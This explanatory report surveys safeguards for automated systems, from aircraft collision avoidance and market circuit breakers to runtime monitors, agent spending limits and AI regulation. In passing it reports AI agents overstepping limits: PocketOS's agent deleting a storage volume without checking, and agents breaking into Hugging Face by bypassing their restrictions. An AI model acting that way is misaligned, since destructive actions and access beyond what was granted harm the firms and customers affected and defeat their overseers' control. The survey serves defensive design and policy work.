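The collision avoidance system ACAS Xa was safer overall than TCAS and issued about 60% fewer advisories. Its safety advantage grew to 47% when one pilot ignored an advisory. TCAS did better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xa also issued no advisory in more of the very close encounters, but only when the aircraft were converging slowly. This did not reduce safety in the simulations.

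*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely ways ACAS X could fail. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) applies mathematical proof to the system's advisories, but models a pilot who responds after a set delay and with a set acceleration. The radar recordings suggest that many pilots do not respond this way.

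The table is easier to test this way than a large learned model, because it is fixed and the same inputs always give the same output. But ACAS Xa has little operating history. A European Union (2025) regulation allowed large aircraft to carry it in place of TCAS only last year, so the evidence that it is better comes mainly from simulation.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) can prevent a collision only if pilots know whether to follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, with one controller in Zurich responsible for both. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

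| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
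| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, but the crew keeps descending | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's order would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, but the controller did not know about the Boeing's TCAS instruction to descend.

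The controller was handling two workstations alone while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him.

The rules also conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Albright (2012) reports in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that US rules already put TCAS first, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, set no priority. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001.

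In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003.

Giving the software priority makes sense here because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other and update every second, whereas the controller's screen updated every 12 seconds. Few systems have these advantages, so the case is weak evidence for letting software overrule people elsewhere. It more strongly supports deciding in advance who has priority, because two instructions that are each reasonable can together cause a fatal accident.

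Engineers had already developed a change to TCAS that could have prevented the collision even though the Tupolev's crew disobeyed the system. According to the BFU report, the modified software would have reversed its advisories during the encounter, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advisory.

### Limits on trading

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) can coordinate evasive maneuvers between two aircraft, but no system coordinates thousands of trading programs in a crisis. Brokers and exchanges limit orders and prices instead.

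A pre-trade check examines each order before it reaches an exchange. It can block an order that is too large, is priced far from the market or would take an account over its limit. A cap of 10,000 shares per order can stop a clerk who types two extra zeros, but not a faulty program that sends a million orders for 100 shares each. The check has to keep a running total across orders to catch that.

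In November 2010, almost two years before Knight Capital's loss, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with market access to have controls that limit their financial exposure. Knight had set its own limit, but no software enforced it. The loss is therefore a reason to build limits into the software, but it provides little evidence of how well an enforced limit works.

A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It works even if nobody understands the fault in the firm's trading program, but the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. If a person has to press the switch, the program keeps trading while that person decides. An automatic trigger avoids this delay but will sometimes cut off a firm that is trading normally.

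Price bands apply to one share at a time. Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades in most large companies' shares at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Bands like these would have prevented the one-cent trades of the Flash Crash. They also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

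A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading when an index falls by a set amount. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall does so again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but did not reach the second after trading resumed. That is encouraging, although central banks were also intervening heavily that month, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

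### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move ended trading for the day.

The market reached both thresholds on the first day. The first halt came at about 13:13, and prices fell quickly to the second threshold when trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reported that on 7 January the first halt began at 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around 10:00. Investors had traded for only about a quarter of an hour. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

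Critics blamed a magnet effect, in which investors who expect trading to stop have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. China's thresholds were also very close together. After a 5% fall, prices had to drop only another 2.1% to reach the 7% threshold that closed the market (93 / 95 ≈ 0.979). In the US, prices have to drop another 6.5% to get from the first threshold to the second.

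Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the trading halts failed to calm the market, delayed its adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility. But another study, of intraday trading on the days of the halts, found no magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster as they approach a limit. Research on price limits for single shares only partly supports the effect. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes earlier findings that it occurs, but is weaker when prices are falling than when they are rising.

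Investors had other reasons to sell that week. A six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Shares also kept falling later in January without the circuit breaker. The breaker therefore probably did not cause the decline, but it may well have sped up the last part of each day's fall, although four triggers over two days are too few to be sure.

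Individual investors dominated this market, so the episode was not a failure of AI. Trading programs could also learn to anticipate a threshold, and they would react to it sooner.

### Markets with no single place to stop

A trading halt works best when most trading happens on exchanges that follow the same rule. If one platform halts, sellers can go to another. Many bonds trade directly between dealers and investors, often without a public price to compare with a price band.

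Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, warned that AI could bring the speed of automated share trading to private or fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective at containing stress than they have been in busy markets. The bond trade that AI agents negotiated for BNY and Microsoft, with human approval, shows that agents have begun to enter this kind of market. Until such markets have a common way to halt trading, they will have to rely more on each firm's own pre-trade limits.

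### A simple controller that takes over

A circuit breaker can stop a market, but an aircraft or a moving car needs something to keep controlling it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how the Simplex architecture maintains control using a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two has control.

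This design is attractive because engineers do not have to prove that the complex controller is safe. They can instead concentrate on the monitor and the safe controller, which are much smaller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still not feasible.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose a learned model drives a car and the safe controller simply brakes. The car needs a distance of

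v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is how quickly they slow the car. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 43 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs about 77 metres. A monitor that assumes a dry road would switch too late, even though every part of the system worked as designed.

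*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a fighter aircraft system that takes control when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then flies a fixed manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. However, Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, so its record shows that an automatic takeover can work, but not whether it would work with a learned model.

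Researchers working on learned models have tried to make the design less restrictive. In the traditional version, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) proposed returning control to the learned controller after the danger has passed and retraining it on what went wrong. They tested this on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

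*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a control system whose backup controller does not have to be verified in advance. The system checks each new plan during operation and, if the plan fails, falls back on an earlier one that passed. The paper includes a proof that this prevents collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and real aircraft may behave differently.

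A safe controller can also cause harm by protecting only its own vehicle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most of these filters check for immediate dangers, such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its task. The driverless taxis that stopped in Wuhan and San Francisco avoided one danger but blocked the road. Pulling over would be a better fallback for a taxi, but it is much harder to verify than braking.

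*GURU* (2026) proposes extending the design to teams of AI agents. Learned agents suggest actions, a conventional program that engineers have checked for accuracy provides the safe alternative, and fixed rules choose between them. This approach is sensible for calculations such as an aircraft's path, but it is harder to apply to an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because nobody can define that agent's safe range as a distance or a speed.

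### Permissions and reversible actions

Engineers can still limit what such an agent can do. A bank might let a payment agent spend at most $500 at a time and $5,000 a day, and pay only suppliers that an employee has approved. The direct loss cannot exceed $5,000 a day, however badly the agent reasons, as long as the bank's payment system enforces the limit and the agent cannot change it. If 1,000 customers use the same agent and it makes the same mistake for all of them, together they could lose $5 million in a day, so the bank also needs a limit on the combined total.

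Companies have restricted the permissions of employees and ordinary programs for decades. Most of the public evidence on restricting AI agents comes from failures. PocketOS's agent had permissions that were too broad, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face bypassed their restrictions.

Another option is to make actions reversible. A cloud provider can keep deleted data for a week, and a bank can hold an unusual payment for an hour before sending it. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and the agent must not have permission to shorten the delay. Cloud providers already offer this protection against human error, but few have reported how often customers use it to undo their agents' mistakes.

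After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six stocks, so the firm had to bear most of its losses. Cancelling more trades would have passed some of those losses to investors who had traded in good faith. It would also discourage people from buying during a crash, when the market most needs buyers, because they could not be sure of keeping what they bought.

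### Staged release

Operators can also limit the harm from a new system by introducing it gradually. They try it in one region or on a small share of decisions, compare the results with the old system's, and expand only if it does well. If a fault affects a share p of decisions, a trial of n independent decisions has a chance of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of including at least one failure. For a fault that affects one decision in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 decisions has a 10% chance, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%.

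Software companies release updates in stages every day, and the FAA extended its SMART tool the same way. By the time of the national expansion, the FAA had counted 180 rerouted flights. Even if none of them had involved a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could have been as high as one in 60 flights, at the 95% confidence level. The early flights could show that the tool often saved time, but there were too few of them to show that serious errors were rare.

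A trial also reveals only the faults that its conditions trigger. The defect in Microsoft's July update, for example, appeared only under heavy traffic. An operator should therefore include a storm, a traffic surge or a simulated outage in a trial before expanding it, and decide beforehand what results would justify expansion.

### Backups built differently

NATS's backup failed because it ran the same program as the main system. A backup with a different design is less likely to share a flaw. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where design diversity is the established defence against common-mode software faults.

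Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has used two types of flight control computer, with different processors and separately written software, so that one programming error is unlikely to disable both.

Separate teams can still make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version. Individual versions were very reliable, but they failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different programmers got them wrong in the same cases.

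Different language models make many of the same errors, so a second model is a weaker backup than it appears. A bank that uses a learned model to detect fraud could keep a short set of hand-written rules as a backup. The rules would normally miss more fraud than the model, but they would be less likely than a second model to fail on the same payments as the first.

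## What regulators require

Independent backups, spending limits and staged releases cost money, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the operator paying for them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. A firm that uses agents for payments or trading may ignore the extra fraud or sharper market swings that others would suffer. Suppose an agent saves a bank £10 million a year but adds £4 million to the bank's own expected losses and £9 million to everyone else's. The bank gains £6 million, although society as a whole loses £3 million.

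Regulation can correct this, but as of December 2026 most binding rules are older ones that apply to any software. Most rules and guidance written specifically for AI are voluntary, still proposed or not yet in force.

| Sector | Binding now | Guidance | Proposed or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and trading | Trading controls, resilience rules, oversight of critical suppliers | International list of sound practices | EU rules on AI credit scoring; market-wide stops for faulty AI (only an idea) |
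| Aviation | Aircraft certification, safety management of air traffic services | US roadmap for AI safety | European rules on trustworthy AI |
| Road traffic | Vehicle approval, local permits such as California's | Advice on AI in industrial control | EU rules on AI safety components |
| Freight and warehouses | General transport, product and workplace law | Advice on AI in industrial control | EU rules on AI that manages workers |

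### Boundaries for AI agents in finance

The most detailed advice for banks comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published in June, lists 12 practices. Under these, a bank might define which actions an AI agent may never take and which need a person's approval. It might require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value. It could also keep the agent out of the payment system, so that a person has to carry out each transaction. The FSB also suggests checking whether staff approve everything an agent recommends.

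Human approval is more practical if it is required only for payments above a set value. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 employees working eight hours each. If only the largest 2% need approval, one employee can check them in under seven hours. But the other 9,800 payments go through without human approval, so the bank also needs a limit on their total value.

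Breeden doubted that people could stay involved in every action an agent takes, and said firms may need more sophisticated ways of assigning responsibility. She also asked how customers can safely authorise an agent to make many purchases, and who should pay when a purchase is wrong.

The FSB's final version, published on 15 October, now advises more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible, because an employee asked to fix a login problem would probably check what was on a storage volume before deleting it, whereas PocketOS's agent deleted one without checking. PYMNTS's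 *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A bank therefore has to repeat its tests when it connects an agent to another system.

The practices in the FSB's draft are not binding, so a bank can ignore them without breaking any rule unless its national regulator adopts something similar. When it released the draft, the FSB (2026) stressed that it did not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. It also did not write the practices to address the latest risks from the most advanced models, although some would help with those risks.

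### What the Bank of England is considering

At its March meeting, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. One reason was that firms thought the technology too unpredictable for core decisions such as lending and trading. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

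By November, the Bank of England was more concerned about agents acting against their users' intentions, but it still proposed no rule specific to agents. The consultation it opened that month with the other UK financial regulators covers cyber risk and resilience in general. The committee also said that regulation should be proportionate and could not be expected to prevent every disruption.

Breeden raised the possibility of a guardrail that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This is a question for research, including the simulations planned for Project Logos, and not yet a proposal. Existing circuit breakers stop all traders, whereas stopping only AI traders would require an exchange to know immediately which orders came from them. EU and UK rules make firms record which algorithm was responsible for a trade, but regulators read those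 records too late to block an order. A selective stop could also remove many buyers at once, as happened in the Flash Crash when firms' programs paused.

Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme allows. She was discussing cyber attacks, but the same arrangement could have helped Revolut's customers when Google's London data centre failed.

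### Suppliers that many banks share

The UK can regulate some technology suppliers directly. The Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party if a failure could threaten the country's financial stability or confidence in its financial system. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. Five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, followed in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

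A designated supplier must identify and manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during a major incident (Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*). Regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole, and banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers (HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026).

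None of the nine mainly develops AI models. A parliamentary committee had asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of the year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, so the regime may cover some of those services. But a bank that buys directly from a specialist such as OpenAI depends on a company the regime does not cover. The Bank of England conceded in November that the regime would only partially address some risks from advanced AI.

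Google's outage came three months after its designation, too soon to judge the regime. Regulators might have found the flaw by asking whether Google had tested its generators with one electricity feed disconnected. But to ask that, they would have needed to know already which dependencies mattered, and their information is still incomplete. From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report their important suppliers in a common format, which should show where many firms rely on the same supplier.

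The EU has a similar system and designated 19 technology companies in November 2025. UK and EU regulators agreed in January to cooperate on overseeing them, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). Cooperation matters because the same few cloud companies serve banks in both the UK and the EU.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and investment firms, argued in its reply to the Financial Stability Board's draft that firms already have suitable ways to manage faulty models, technology failures and outside suppliers (GFMA, 2026). It said that a separate set of AI rules would duplicate this work, and that different rules in each country would make it harder for a global bank to run one consistent system.

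Past accidents partly support GFMA's position. A rule that applied only to AI would not have covered Knight Capital, NATS or the Amazon database failure. An automatic limit on Knight's positions would have worked whatever kind of software was placing the orders. EU trading rules similarly require firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once and to receive monitoring alerts within five seconds of a problem.

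GFMA also objected to any wording that might require human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk tasks, automatic checks may work better than manual ones that add little. Anthropic's test of coding agents supports this argument, because an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. In its final advice, the FSB asks for closer supervision mainly where the risk is high, which is compatible with GFMA's position.

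The argument is weaker where a firm cannot control the danger alone. GFMA itself complained that AI suppliers give banks too little information, that banks may lack the bargaining power to demand more, and that replacing a supplier may be difficult. It wants authorities to treat dependence on a few AI companies as a risk to the whole system and not leave each bank to manage it. In effect, it is asking for more regulation of suppliers. Correlated trading is also beyond one bank's control, because even thorough testing of its own agents doesn't show what everyone else's will do. Breeden also doubted that rules written without autonomous agents in mind would remain sufficient.

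### Why certification fits learned models badly

Aviation has stricter software rules than the other sectors. US and European regulators accept a standard called DO-178C for software on airliners. Its most demanding level applies when a fault could cause a catastrophe. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link the code back to a requirement. Their tests must exercise every instruction and every condition that affects a decision.

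This kind of tracing catches real mistakes. An engineer who traced NATS's requirement on duplicate waypoints to the code should have found that no code implemented it. Tracing from the code back to the requirements would have exposed Knight's Power Peg function, which no current requirement justified.

Regulators rely on a disciplined process partly because testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

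A learned model can satisfy the process while defeating its purpose. A typical layer of a neural network calculates

y = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and W and b are numbers set by training. The max function replaces negative results with zero. A programmer can write this in a few lines, trace each line to a requirement and run all of them with a single image. But whether the model recognises a runway in the rain depends on millions of numbers in W and b, and no single one of them implements "recognise a runway". Perfect coverage of the code says almost nothing about how the model will behave.

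### What aviation regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed an alternative in 2020, which EASA has since developed under the name learning assurance. Developers first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model may be used. They show that their data represent those conditions, record how they trained the model, and test it on data not used in training. They test it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because converting it to run there can change its results. In service, a monitor checks for conditions outside the approved domain.

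Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data rather than the code, and it is difficult to show that data are complete. Suppose engineers describe a runway camera's surroundings with ten conditions, such as light, rain and approach angle, and divide each into five bands. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations. Many will be too rare to photograph, so engineers have to argue that a smaller sample covers the ones that matter. This is reasonable, but it provides weaker assurance than tracing every instruction in a simple program.

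In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal starts with systems that assist people or work alongside them under human supervision, and with models that learn from a fixed set of data. It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, so it does not yet cover either the models that researchers are training to control simulated air traffic or agents that run on large language models.

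The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also favours starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A safety case for a fixed model remains valid until someone changes the model or its surroundings, whereas a model that keeps learning can invalidate its own test results. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design and use it are responsible for it. The FSB took a similar view when it dropped its "synthetic employees".

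SMART is a planning tool used on the ground, so aircraft certification does not cover it. The FAA assesses changes to its air traffic systems through its own safety management process, which a separate office within the agency oversees. The FAA is therefore the buyer, operator and regulator of the tool. An outside regulator could have made the FAA publish the results that SMART had to achieve before the national expansion, though it might not have stopped the expansion.

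### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, these components protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the service to run. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres.

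A learned model that detects a car driving the wrong way and closes the motorway would probably qualify, but one that only shortens queues at traffic lights probably would not, unless a malfunction could endanger people. Older programs may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

| Area | What the Act reaches | High-risk rules apply from |
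|---|---|---|
| Road traffic management | AI safety components | 2 December 2027 |
| Cars and lorries | AI safety components, indirectly through vehicle approval | Set by future vehicle rules |
| Aviation | AI safety components, indirectly through aviation law | Set by future aviation rules |
| Banking | Credit scoring of individuals | 2 December 2027 |
| Logistics | AI that assigns work according to workers' behaviour or traits | 2 December 2027 |

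For aircraft, air traffic equipment and road vehicles, the Act mostly requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes each sector's rules. EASA's proposal is partly a response to this requirement. In banking, the Act protects people from unfair decisions about loans, but its high-risk list does not include trading or payments, and it specifically exempts fraud detection.

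The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed this year postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. For AI built into products that the Act regulates directly, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028.

Once the rules apply, suppliers will have to manage risks, keep logs and design systems so that people can supervise and stop them. They will also have to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, although research suggests that awareness does little to prevent it. A requirement to make systems robust, with backups if necessary, looks more useful. Suppliers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. That wording might exclude a failure like the one at NATS, which engineers repaired the same day.

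### Advice for operators

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from several allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical systems such as railway signals, pumps and conveyor belts. The agencies advise operators to first check whether AI is the right tool, to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety, and to make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. They warn strongly against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control system for analysis, so that the AI has no permanent access to that system.

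This last measure limits harm even if the model is wrong or an attacker takes it over, because the model can only advise. It also removes much of the saving from automation, since someone still has to act on the advice.

In 2026 CISA and its partners followed this with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. They recommend starting agents on low-risk tasks, giving them no more access than they need, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. Both documents are voluntary. They are most useful to smaller operators, such as a port or a bus company, that have no specialist regulator for their use of AI.

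### Would the rules have prevented the failures?

The table compares some of the failures with the rule or advice that bears on each most directly.

| Failure | Most relevant rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | US controls on market access, binding at the time | Much smaller loss if Knight had complied |
| NATS, 2023 | Software assurance | Could have found the missing requirement |
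| Waymo, 2025 | California's new emergency rules | Faster answers, but not necessarily clear streets |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Allied advice on agents | Would have prevented the deletion, if followed |
| Google in London, 2026 | UK oversight of critical suppliers | Might have prompted the missing test |
| Many AI traders selling together (simulated) | Existing circuit breakers | Would pause the fall, but only after it began |

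Knight's case shows that a rule should not be judged by its wording alone. The SEC's requirement had been in force for about a year, but the firm's systems did not enforce its limit. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, far less than its trading losses. If the prospect of such losses did not make the firm test its controls, a smaller fine was unlikely to. An inspector who asked the firm to show the limit blocking a test order would have found the gap in minutes.

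In the PocketOS case, by contrast, no regulator was responsible for checking whether a small software company followed the sound advice to restrict an agent's access. The rental firms that lost their bookings had even less chance of finding out. Larger operators also depend on small suppliers, so a rule that covers only an operator's own systems can miss an agent that has too much access at a supplier.

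Some of the largest gaps lie between regulators. One AI company might supply a bank, an airline and a parcel firm, but the UK's critical supplier regime considers only the danger to finance, and aviation regulators look mainly at aviation. The AI Act comes closer to a general solution because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whichever industry uses them. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. But they concern what the model might do, and offer little protection if the service stops.

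Safety rules also tend to miss software whose purpose is efficiency. Navigation apps, stock planning and airline crew scheduling rarely injure anyone directly, so they fall outside most of the AI rules. Even Southwest's penalty did not concern its crew planning. A regulator could limit how long an essential service may be unavailable and require operators to show in a drill that they can stay within that limit. The limit would apply whether the outage came from a failed router, a bad flight plan or an AI agent. UK banks already work under rules of this kind.
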